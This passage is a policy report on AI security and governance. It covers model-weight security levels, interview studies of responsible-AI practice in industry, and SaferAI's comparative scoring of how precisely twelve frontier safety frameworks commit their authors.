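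*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports that some programmers who used AI coding assistants without formal guidance invented their own safeguards, such as restricting the assistant's permissions or asking it to look for remaining security problems once the code worked. These safeguards helped, but less experienced programmers mostly did not use them.

Outsiders can learn little about the security of most commercial agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 of them and finds that most come with no information on safety evaluations. Only four have a system card for the agent itself rather than the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Tests of the model alone can miss risks created by connecting it to tools. Eight of the 30 agents, mostly ones that operate a web browser, have had known security incidents or reported concerns.

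### Existing security teams and unclear ownership

Security guidance is easier to put into practice than general governance guidance, because many organizations already have people, tools and audits they can use to apply it. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) calls the NIST framework an operating model and OWASP's list of weaknesses a field manual. It suggests that a team can write a set of attacks for each weakness and define what counts as a failure. A security tester can start on that the same week, whereas an organization must decide who has authority over what before it can follow NIST's instruction to "govern". In DSIT's 2026 market survey, the most common service for AI systems was penetration testing, in which a hired specialist tries to break in. Customers already knew this service, and security firms had adapted it for AI.

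Customers and insurers also push companies toward security measures. One example is Cyber Essentials, a UK certificate for basic IT security with nothing specific to AI. The share of large businesses that held it rose from 21% to 35% in a year, according to DSIT's breaches survey. Businesses told interviewers that clients asked for it or that it made insurance affordable. Companies have faced less of this pressure over AI security so far. When DSIT asked AI security firms what would lead them to offer more services, 71% named much higher demand from clients and 51% named legislation.

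Price may also be an obstacle, although DSIT concludes that it is unlikely to be a significant one for smaller organizations. The firms estimated that 35% of their AI security services are free to the client and that 37% cost £50,000 or more a year. Prices that high would rule out many small businesses, unless the free services cover what they need.

The main weakness is that often nobody is clearly responsible for AI security. In the companies Mink and colleagues studied, machine-learning and security teams worked separately and had not clearly agreed who should defend the models. Several data scientists saw security as a completely separate field. Responsibility is also unclear at senior levels. When ISACA asked in 2026 who would bear ultimate responsibility for AI, 28% of respondents named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer and 13% the chief information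 security officer, while 20% did not know.

Security can also be neglected when it is unclear whether the buyer or the supplier is responsible for it. Some organizations in the 2020 interviews expected their cloud providers to have made the models robust. In DSIT's 2024 survey, by contrast, 39% of businesses expected no particular security features from AI companies and another 33% were unsure. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* finds that platforms for building agents generally make protective features optional, so a buyer who assumes the supplier has handled security may never switch them on.

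Some of the advice is also hard to follow, and even a company with willing staff and clear ownership could struggle with it. OWASP recommends vetting data and models before use, but *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a study of security problems that developers reported in AI projects, finds that this is often difficult because outsiders can't see inside the data or the model. The problem developers reported most often was incompatibility between software components, which existing frameworks had largely overlooked.

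### Model weights and the case for secrecy

Frontier developers also have to protect the weights of their most capable models, which rival companies or foreign states might want to steal. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels for this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Each level corresponds to the strongest kind of attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop.

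| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Organized cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies when the theft is a top priority |

The security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* are based on 38 distinct ways of attacking the weights, according to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. SL5 is still largely a goal. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026.

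In *Security*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI on protecting data centers and weights, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. This is one specialist's impression, and the speaker noted that the level each developer has reached is "not publicly stated anywhere".

RAND is similarly cautious in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which extends the levels to the techniques and know-how behind a model. It suggests that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels, because these resemble good practice across the industry. RAND also considers this know-how harder to protect than weights, since an employee can give it away in a conversation.

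Developers describe some of their protections. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had more than 100 security controls to protect its model weights, including a requirement that two people approve access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Outsiders can tell from this that the company has considered theft, but not how well the controls work. When researchers compared companies' disclosures with their pledges to the White House, the average score for weight security was 17%, possibly in part because companies keep some protections secret.

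Developers have a legitimate reason not to disclose their security measures. A list of the controls protecting a model's weights, and especially of the gaps in them, would help a thief plan the theft. Disclosing only the security level can also help an attacker, because organized criminals who learn that a developer is at SL2 know they would probably succeed. But the public can't tell whether a developer is silent to protect the weights or to hide that it has neglected its security.

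The argument for secrecy is stronger for some facts than for others. A developer could publish which executive is responsible for weight security and that an outside team tests the defenses every year, because a thief gains little from knowing either. For the rest, an inspector could examine the evidence in confidence and publish only a conclusion. RAND researchers have studied the enforced security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors for lessons that the US government and frontier developers could use.

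## What practitioners say about using frameworks at work

A team uses a framework when the framework changes the team's daily work. For example, if an engineer at Larkfield, the invented company, runs the urgency test on 1,000 patients' messages only because the company's policy requires it, the team is using the policy. If the engineer would have run the same test anyway, Larkfield complies with its policy, but the policy has had no effect on the work. A company can also implement a framework without using it, by hiring a safety officer and buying testing tools while its engineers work as before.

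Most of what researchers know about how frameworks are used comes from talking to the people who build AI products. Their studies usually concern responsible AI, a broad term for efforts to make AI systems fair, transparent and safe. They cover company principles, guidelines and checklists more often than rules on catastrophic risk. Many focus on fairness, which here usually means that a system should not work worse for some groups of people than for others.

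### A review of 161 studies

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 studies with an average of 27 participants, while 28 studies used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers question people about their work as they do it, and only two ran controlled experiments. These studies are therefore much better evidence of how practitioners describe their work than of what frameworks accomplish.

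Participants from the United States and the United Kingdom dominate the studies, and only nine studies included anyone from Asia. The review gives conflicting shares for US participants (about 80% of studies in one passage and 38% in another), but the pattern holds under either figure. The review excludes studies confined to government agencies. Most of the studies look at older kinds of AI, such as predictive models, rather than systems that generate text or images. Deng and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that researchers still need to study, so the findings describe ordinary product teams better than frontier developers.

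Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they review. They know the field well, but they are partly summarizing their own work, and Microsoft publishes some of the tools the review discusses. These ties don't seem to have softened their conclusions, since their most common complaint is that companies fail to support the work.

### What has improved

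In the studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or transparency as relevant to their jobs. When anyone tested for unfairness, it was often one motivated employee. Studies since 2023 describe specialist roles such as AI ethics specialist and responsible-AI engineer, along with mandatory internal policies, review committees and routine fairness tests. At some companies, documenting a model's performance well now counts toward an employee's targets. Two of the studies also found practitioners working NIST's AI Risk Management Framework into company procedures, which is more direct evidence of use than the survey figures on how many teams were trained on it.

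Part of this trend may come from a change in whom researchers interview. Once companies appoint fairness specialists, researchers can recruit them, and specialists will report more testing than general developers did in 2019. Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners saw a broad shift toward treating AI ethics as an important issue, although their answers may partly reflect a change in what they felt they ought to say to a researcher.

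The evidence on fairness checklists is weaker than the review implies. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners at 12 technology companies to write a fairness checklist that covers a system from the first idea to its launch and later changes. Deng and colleagues report that teams rarely used fairness checklists at the time. They see a "notable shift" in a later study, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* by Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in which practitioners adapted the checklist to their own systems and routines.

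But the later study had only 13 participants, from seven organizations. The researchers recruited people with experience of fairness problems and gave them the checklist. Four of the 13 had used an AI ethics or fairness checklist before, and three of them had used this one. The study shows that some teams use checklists and that experienced people can adapt them, but it can't show how many more teams use them than in 2020.

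### Too little time and too few people

More than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies often give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. The complaint has come up in most places where researchers have asked, from the earliest studies to the latest, but the count doesn't show what share of companies do this.

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the low priority of responsible AI affected the people working on it. In late 2019 the researchers interviewed 26 people, 21 of them in the United States, at 19 organizations. Fourteen worked on responsible AI alone. Eleven did it as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and one interviewee said that many volunteers struggled to fit the work into their performance reviews. Employers mostly judged interviewees on work that brought in revenue, and product teams tracked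 figures such as clicks and customer losses, which a successful fairness fix may not improve.

Most of the organizations acted only under outside pressure, so some employees asked in meetings what would happen if the investigative newsroom ProPublica found out. Several employees said colleagues listened to their concerns because of their seniority. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible-AI team had noticed ethical problems but said more senior people made the decisions. In organizations like these, whether a team uses a framework can depend on who works there, and some of the interviewees had left by October 2020.

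Dedicated jobs have become more common since then, but Deng and colleagues find that responsible-AI teams remain small compared with the teams that build products. Responsible-AI teams often have to work within the product team's schedule, which may leave time only for a superficial test. Managers tend to push back when a check would cost money or delay a launch. Checks are even harder for startups, because many are struggling to stay in business and have no dedicated team.

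More than 120 of the studies also report that people lack the knowledge or training for the work, so practitioners who do get the time may not know how to use it. In a 2022 study led by Deng, some participants tried to prevent bias by deleting sensitive details, such as a person's sex, from the data. This often fails because a model can infer a person's sex from other details. It also makes it harder for the team to check whether men and women get different results. In a 2023 study led by Balayn, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding which ones suited their system. The tools had changed these teams' daily work but had not necessarily made their systems fairer.

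### Guidance that teams cannot apply as written

More than 100 of the studies report that guidance is too abstract for real projects. Bughin (2024), for example, surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe and found that organizations struggled to apply the guidelines published by large technology companies, mainly because the guidelines were not tied to particular stages of development.

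A typical guideline might tell a team to make sure its system works equally well for everyone. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) examines what happens when teams try to do this. The researchers interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at 10 major companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners.

A team first has to decide which groups to compare. One interviewee said people usually start with ethnicity and gender, but the right groups depend on the product. For a program that grades writing, the important difference may be whether the writer is a native speaker.

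Next, the team needs to know who belongs to which group. Privacy law and school rules often prevent companies that sell software to US schools from collecting this information. A team working on automated hiring built a tool that guessed people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but found it unreliable and decided against using it.

The team also needs enough examples from each group. An engineer on an essay-scoring product said the program needed high-scoring essays by African American students to score such students fairly, but its data contained very few. Finding more would have meant paying to score many extra essays. A team that wants to follow the guideline can therefore still run into several obstacles.

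Without a workable check, many teams waited for complaints. One software engineer told Holstein and colleagues that "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". In the survey, 51% said it was at least very accurate that their teams often found serious problems only after releasing a system. By contrast, interviewees said their teams looked for security problems in advance, which fits the evidence that security guidance benefits from companies' existing habits and staff. Only 21% of respondents said their team gave fairness a lot of priority, and 36% said it gave fairness none.

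Later studies report similar gaps. Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in practice*, asked 34 practitioners how they dealt with privacy, security, transparency and fairness. Twenty had encountered privacy issues in their projects, but only 13 had encountered fairness issues, perhaps because some did not recognize them. Most lacked practical guidelines, as well as tools for the late stages of a project. The study is weak evidence on its own because it is small and the two researchers who categorized the answers agreed only modestly more often than expected by chance, but its findings are consistent with those of the larger studies.

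Adapting a general framework to a company's own product takes work that employers may not recognize. Teams use the checklist that Madaio and colleagues tested in 2024 to list the people a system could affect, the benefits for each group and the possible harms. Someone has to find out who those people are, persuade colleagues to spend time on the question and fit the work into the project's schedule. The researchers found that colleagues and employers undervalued this work, and that it was unclear who should own the adapted checklist. Adapting it did seem to help teams develop a shared language for discussing fairness. Guidance written for a single industry might leave teams less to adapt, but there is still little research on it.

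Sometimes the advice is clear but conflicts with what the company wants. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared advice on involving stakeholders (anyone with an interest in a system) during development with the practices of 130 AI practitioners. The advice came from 56 documents by 29 governmental, international and nonprofit organizations. Twenty-six of the organizations recommended involving stakeholders partly to give affected people more power over decisions about AI, but only 11% of the practitioners gave that as a reason. The most common reason, which 58% chose, was to understand stakeholders' needs, and interviews suggested that this mostly meant the needs of customers and users.

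In the same survey, 28% of practitioners said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public in developing it. One interviewee described pressure from management to "try and get the answers that we want" from stakeholders. The same person had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and said managers cared mainly about bad publicity. The study compares what the documents recommend with ordinary practice, so it doesn't show that these practitioners had read the guidance and ignored it. Many companies may never have adopted any of the 56 documents.

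### How a check becomes a form to fill in

Suppose Larkfield adds the question "Have you considered the effects on different groups of patients?" to its release form. The first time, the engineers meet for an hour, notice that all the test messages are in English, and start looking for a clinician who can label Spanish ones. At the next release they are short of time and nothing about the patients seems to have changed, so an engineer copies the previous answer. The safety officer has a dozen forms to read that week and checks only that each one is complete. Nobody would get credit for a closer look, and it might delay the release. Within a year, the engineers always answer yes without thinking about patients.

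The form still produces a record, which may satisfy a manager or a customer. But if the clinician never arrives, the procedure does nothing for Spanish-speaking patients, which is means–ends decoupling.

In 2020, Madaio and colleagues found that most AI ethics checklists consisted of yes-or-no questions, which make a difficult judgment look like simple compliance. Their 2024 study describes a team that filled in a documentation template for one dataset and then adapted it for another that seemed similar. The adapted version left out sections that turned out to be highly relevant to the second dataset. In several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners feared that a lack of time and staff was turning their procedures into box-ticking.

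Deng and colleagues also warn of decoupling, which they call symbolic compliance. They draw a parallel with legal scholar Lauren Edelman's research on how US employers responded to anti-discrimination laws. Employers created professional personnel departments and formal procedures, which could become disconnected from fairer treatment of employees.

Aviation had similar trouble with checklists. Madaio and colleagues describe research that followed a series of airline crashes in the 1980s in which pilots had misused checklists. Pilots skipped or combined items when they thought another check already covered them, and so missed critical actions. Aircraft manufacturers had often written the checklists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own routines. The researchers recommended designing checklists to fit an airline's procedures and letting the airline customize them.

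Madaio and colleagues suggested in 2020 that a structural engineer's checklist is a closer model for AI than a pilot's list of known steps. Structural engineers use checklists to make sure that the right people have met and discussed the risks, many of which nobody can list in advance. Larkfield's form could ask who discussed the effects on patients and what they changed as a result, and an engineer filling it in could not answer honestly by copying the last form.

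Even a routine form can help, because it leaves a signed statement that someone may have to answer for and gives a worried employee an official place to raise a concern. Practitioners in the 2020 study thought checklists could strengthen the position of colleagues who were pushing for fairness on their own, if the checklists fit into existing work and the company's culture supported them.

### What interviews cannot establish

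Nearly all of these studies rely on what people say about themselves and their employers, which researchers can rarely check against company records. Interviewees and survey respondents may flatter their employers, but someone who has struggled for years to get a budget may describe the company as more indifferent than it is.

The way researchers find participants adds to the problem, because they rely heavily on personal contacts and recommendations.

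| Study | Participants | How the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|
| Holstein and colleagues | 35 interviewed, 267 surveyed | Company contacts, teams whose products had drawn bad press, recommendations, online forums |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 interviewed | Recommendations from other participants |
| Madaio and colleagues, 2024 | 13 took part in a checklist exercise | Emails, message boards on AI fairness, recommendations |
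| Baldassarre and colleagues | 23 surveyed, 11 interviewed | Emails to the researchers' own contacts, who passed them on |
| Kallina and colleagues | 130 surveyed, 10 of them interviewed | 99 through Prolific, a site that recruits paid participants, and the rest through online networks |

Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have been unusually motivated to make their products fairer. If so, typical teams probably did less than the study reports. Many people they approached declined interviews because they feared bad publicity or losing trade secrets, so the sample may also lack some of the companies with the most to hide.

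Interviews can't show how common a practice is, and they are weak evidence of cause and effect. A product manager may sincerely believe that a checklist changed a decision, but can't know what the team would have decided without it. Interviews are much better for identifying obstacles. When people at different companies describe the same shortage of time or the same missing data, they are unlikely to have all invented it.

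### An experiment with a code of ethics

An experiment can provide a comparison that interviews lack. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. The code covers computing in general, not just AI, but like most AI frameworks it asks people to apply broad principles to particular cases.

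The researchers gave an online questionnaire to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, were told that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others were told that the ACM code was the backbone, and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text.

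Everyone then read 11 vignettes, each a short description of a situation that calls for a decision, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleaner only when it detected an official inspection. In another, they chose between copying data to a personal drive to continue work at home and staying late at the office.

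The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any vignette. In the emissions case, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

Because everyone faced identical situations and chance decided who saw the code, a large difference between the groups would probably have been due to the code. But the groups were small, so the experiment would probably have missed the effect if reading the code had changed the choice of one professional in ten. In some vignettes, the code could also have changed few answers. In the one about the personal drive, for example, 59 of the 63 students chose to stay late. The comparison group had also read that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested whether a detailed code adds anything to a general statement.

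Vignettes measure what people say they would do. McNamara and colleagues chose them partly because, in trial interviews, people couldn't always remember making ethical decisions at work or were uncomfortable discussing them. People risk nothing by choosing the honest option in a questionnaire, but they may lose a promotion by refusing a manager's request, so answers to vignettes may make developers look more ethical than they are. But an employer can do more than show people a code once. It can train staff, discuss difficult cases and support employees who refuse an order. The experiment tested the effect of reading a text, so it provides little evidence about frameworks that companies have implemented. Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results. Several found fewer unethical choices among people who had a code, and others found no effect.

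The students' knowledge of the news was a better predictor of their answers. When the researchers asked whether they had recognized any news stories, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of the 19 had been willing to write the cheating software. Of the other 44, 12 had been willing. McNamara and colleagues suggest that helping developers connect their own decisions with well-known failures might influence them more than a code does. But this comparison was not randomized, and students who follow such news may already have been more careful.

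## How precisely frontier safety frameworks commit their authors

The ACM code leaves so much to judgment that two developers can make opposite choices and both believe they followed it. Governments and the public expect more precise commitments from frontier safety frameworks, because they want to know in advance what a company will do when one of its models becomes dangerous. A commitment is precise if an outsider could say what conduct would break it.

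A commitment can be precise without including a number, as in "Two named executives must sign before every release." It can also be precise but hard to check. Anthropic requires two people to approve access to its model weights, but only insiders can see whether staff follow this rule.

### Three wordings

Numerical limits on deployment are the easiest commitments to test. In 2025, for example, xAI promised to release a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Such a limit can be lax, but anyone who knows the score can tell whether a release breaks it, as long as the framework also specifies who runs the test and on which version of the model.

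The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades AI companies, reports that Anthropic's 2026 framework replaced a promise to pause on its own if necessary with a promise to "consider" a pause, depending on what competitors do. The new promise is almost impossible to break, because a company could keep it by briefly discussing a pause and deciding against it. It would be more precise if it required the directors to vote by a set date and publish their reasons, even though they could still vote to carry on.

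The third wording is a promise to develop safeguards later. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, quote Google DeepMind's statement that it is "actively researching approaches" to models that reach its highest level of concern for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Google DeepMind would break this commitment only by giving up the research. Magic, which develops coding models, also postponed some of its work, but according to METR it promised to develop detailed tests for dangerous abilities before deploying frontier coding models. Magic would therefore break its promise if it deployed such a model without the tests.

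### Why compliance depends on the wording

Larkfield, the invented company, broke its own policy when it released an update that missed 3% of urgent messages, because the policy allowed at most 2%. If the policy had instead told the safety officer to "consider whether the miss rate is acceptable", the officer could have approved the same update, with the same effect on patients, and Larkfield would have complied.

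A compliance record therefore means little unless the reader knows how precise the framework is. A company that sometimes breaks an exacting framework may be more careful than one that has never broken a vague one. The company with the exacting framework is also more likely to be caught breaking it, which gives companies a reason to write vaguely.

Google's framework sets a vague trigger for evaluations: a model update that brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, in February 2026 Google released a new version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a test of symbolic reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model. The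 higher score could be called a material increase, though Google could answer that the underlying model had not changed. Model Republic notes that no independent body settles such disputes before a release.

### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

Stelling, Murray and their co-authors at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, produced the most detailed assessment of what frontier safety frameworks commit companies to do. Their study, revised in March 2026, scores the twelve developers that published frameworks after the 2024 Seoul summit on 65 criteria each. SaferAI published a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

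The criteria come from an earlier proposal, by SaferAI researchers and others, that drew on risk management in aviation, nuclear power and banking. They fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgment, 50% for a moderately detailed commitment and 100% for an exemplary one. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will". Two researchers divided up the initial scoring, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. They ignored system cards because these may describe something a company did once rather than what it promises to keep doing.

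Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The other scores were 24% for G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, 21% for Meta, 20% for Google DeepMind, 18% each for Microsoft and Amazon, 16% each for xAI and NVIDIA, 11% for Magic, 10% for the South Korean company Naver and 8% for Cohere. The median was 18%. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which may partly explain G42's relatively high score.

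These totals reflect coverage as well as precision, because a framework loses points both for vague wording and for leaving out a subject. A company that made three precise promises and nothing else would score very low. The individual criteria are more informative about precision than the totals.

METR compared the same twelve companies but recorded only whether each framework contained each of nine common elements. It found provisions on accountability and on updating the framework in all twelve, and on the timing or frequency of evaluations in nine. But Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies 10% or less for evaluation frequency, so at least four of the nine that METR counted scored that low. The results differ because METR also counted general promises to test before deployment, while SaferAI wanted a regular schedule. Naver scored 90% for promising to evaluate every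 three months or whenever performance increased sixfold.

### The peer ceiling

Even the best framework scored only about a third of the possible points. To address whether the criteria are too demanding, SaferAI calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion, using the usual weights. That score is 54%, three times the median.

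In governance, for example, such a company would have four things that no actual company has together: an executive in charge of its framework, as at Anthropic (75%); a risk committee of senior managers, as at G42 (90%); a group like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (90%); and named executives responsible for particular risks, as at Microsoft (75%).

| Group of criteria | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling | Gap between median and ceiling |
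|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% | 55 points |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% | 33 points |
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% | 31 points |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% | 22 points |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies could close the governance gap by adopting the risk officers, risk committees and internal auditors that banks and nuclear operators have long had. In risk analysis, even the best existing practices are weak, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out how to measure these risks well.

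The ceiling probably somewhat overstates what companies could easily achieve. Each of the 780 scores involves some judgment, and taking the highest of twelve tends to select the most generous judgments. Also, 16 of the 65 top scores belong to companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A company whose models are unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold can make a bold promise more easily because it will probably not have to act on it.

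### How much risk is acceptable?

Risk tolerance is the most risk a company is willing to accept. SaferAI wants companies to state it as a probability and a severity, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. None of the twelve does. Meta scored highest on defining its tolerance, at 22%, partly for describing the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from scams. OpenAI and xAI put numbers on severity, but neither states what probability of such an event it would accept. xAI's threshold for misuse is "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages".

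If a framework doesn't state a tolerance, outsiders have little to check a word like "acceptable" against. OpenAI's framework, for instance, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in OpenAI's tests, but the framework sets no minimum refusal rate, so outsiders can't tell whether 80% would have stopped the release. The problem is common to all the companies scored, none of which got above 10% for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a rule that attempts to trick the model must succeed less than 1% of the time.

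Companies are more precise about security than about preventing misuse. The best score for measures that protect model weights was 74%, compared with 40% for measures against misuse. Google DeepMind ties its thresholds to RAND's security levels, a published scale that lets a company make a fairly precise promise without revealing its defenses.

Capability thresholds are also mostly vague, and eight companies scored 10% or less for quantifying them. OpenAI is a partial exception. One of its thresholds for AI self-improvement is met when a generational advance, such as from its model o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months.

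A fixed baseline can add precision too. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is about giving novices "meaningful" help compared with the tools available in 2021, according to the wordings METR collected. Microsoft's thresholds refer to a "meaningful uplift" but name no date. An evaluator could therefore compare a new Microsoft model with other recent chatbots and find little uplift, even if all of them are dangerous. OpenAI's date rules out that comparison, although deciding what counts as "meaningful" still takes a lot of judgment.

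### Risks that nobody has listed

Most of the frameworks cover two to four kinds of danger, usually including weapons and cyberattacks. Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% for committing to look for dangers outside their lists, and the other three scored 10%. One way to look is open-ended red teaming, in which experts probe a model without deciding beforehand what they expect to find. In an earlier version of its framework, OpenAI did promise a dedicated team effort to identify new categories of risk.

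A safety framework commits a company only on the risks it mentions. Even if its thresholds for biology and hacking are precise, the public can't learn from them what the company would do if its model proved dangerous in some other way.

### Discretionary language and missing auditors

Discretionary language, such as "may", "as appropriate" or "if deemed necessary", leaves a decision to the company that the wording is supposed to bind. Stelling and colleagues found it in most of the frameworks' provisions on pausing. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026), a study of how frameworks change, ranks commitments on a scale from "must" down to "may". If a company promises tests "including" tests for hacking, Zhu treats the hacking tests as part of the promise, but if the company lists them with "for example", it can drop them without breaking the promise.

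SaferAI's scores don't fully capture these differences. Four companies shared the top score of 50% for a policy of stopping when safeguards fall short. They included OpenAI, for its commitment to halt development at the Critical level, and xAI, which wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are material and unjustifiable. An outsider could describe conduct that breaks OpenAI's promise, even if people disagree about what "halt" covers, but it is hard to see what would break xAI's. METR didn't include xAI among the eight companies with conditions for halting development.

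Some provisions leave the company less discretion but depend on what its rivals do. Meta's critical threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. In the version of its framework that SaferAI scored, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor developed a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards. If several companies use such clauses, one company's lower standards can give the rest a reason to lower theirs. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, argues that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful companies if competitors continue with weaker safeguards.

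Vague wording would matter less if someone independent examined how companies used their discretion. An internal auditor, who works for the company but not for the team making the decisions, could do some of this. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0% on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, with 50%, for placing its framework under independent internal audit, though it didn't make clear whether the auditors would examine the risks themselves or only the paperwork. Companies were much clearer about who decides, and ten scored at least 50% for their procedures for approving development and release.

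### Are the criteria fair?

Aviation and nuclear power developed their safety practices over decades, partly by learning from accidents, while frontier AI companies have had only a few years. SaferAI accepts that low scores may be natural in a young field and describes its criteria as aspirational. It chose them because regulators and investors may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other high-risk industries. It also argues that AI companies may be unable to learn from accidents if the first serious one is irreversible. The peer ceiling is a better reply to the objection that the scores are unfair, because it rests on provisions that companies have already published. But it supports demands for better governance more than for a numerical risk tolerance, which no company has produced.

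A second objection is that companies may do more than they publish, which is surely true of security. xAI scored 0% on measures to protect its weights because it wrote only that it had "appropriate information security standards", while Amazon scored 74% with nearly three pages of detail. xAI's score doesn't show that it had no security. SaferAI replies that its criteria cover practices that companies should document publicly, and that outsiders can't tell good undisclosed practice from neglect without independent audits. This reply is stronger for governance than for security, where developers have a legitimate reason to keep some defenses secret. Scores can also overstate what a company does if it doesn't keep its promises.

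Whether companies should make precise commitments at all is hard to settle while the science is so young, because a bad threshold could make a company spend its effort on the wrong danger. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, an early advocate of such policies writes that a large voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal, and that the aims included building common knowledge about risks and giving regulators company practices to treat as a minimum standard.

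Stelling and colleagues accept that flexibility may be appropriate in frameworks that help a company learn, but they distinguish these from frameworks that let outsiders hold a company to account. They conclude that the current texts are better suited to learning, while new laws in California and the European Union increasingly treat them as tools of accountability. A regulator looking for a minimum standard would also need precisely written practices.

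Scientific uncertainty justifies some kinds of vagueness better than others. Even if nobody knows which test result would show that a model can help build a weapon, a company can commit to a testing schedule, name the person who decides and promise to publish the reasons. Anthropic scored 100% on evaluation frequency by setting both a time interval and an increase in computing power that would require new tests.

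### New versions and newer grades

Zhu's collection of framework versions shows that six of the twelve companies have replaced the text SaferAI scored: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. OpenAI still uses the version SaferAI scored, and the other five have published only one labeled version. The replacements aren't always more precise, and some weaken earlier commitments. Zhu recommends that researchers state which version they scored and rescore the framework after each revision.

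A score given to an earlier version of a framework can overstate or understate how precise the current version is. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, which took effect in February 2026, loosened the promise to pause, but it also has sections on when risk reports are published, what they contain, and how Anthropic selects outside reviewers. Some of these could be precise commitments even where the safety goals are not.

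The Future of Life Institute's index, a newer comparison, covers evidence up to June 3, 2026. For safety frameworks, its reviewers gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. SaferAI ranked the five companies in the same order, except that it put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. The index uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, so this agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent assessments would provide, although the index's own reviewers chose the grades and how to weight each indicator.

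The reviewers found many of the same weaknesses in the newer texts. Companies still rarely quantified their thresholds, so the public had little idea what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leaders could override its Safety Advisory Group, and it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without executives' agreement. xAI set numerical thresholds but did not define a decision-maker or procedure connecting them to a release, and the reviewers judged the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

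## Scoring companies against their public pledges

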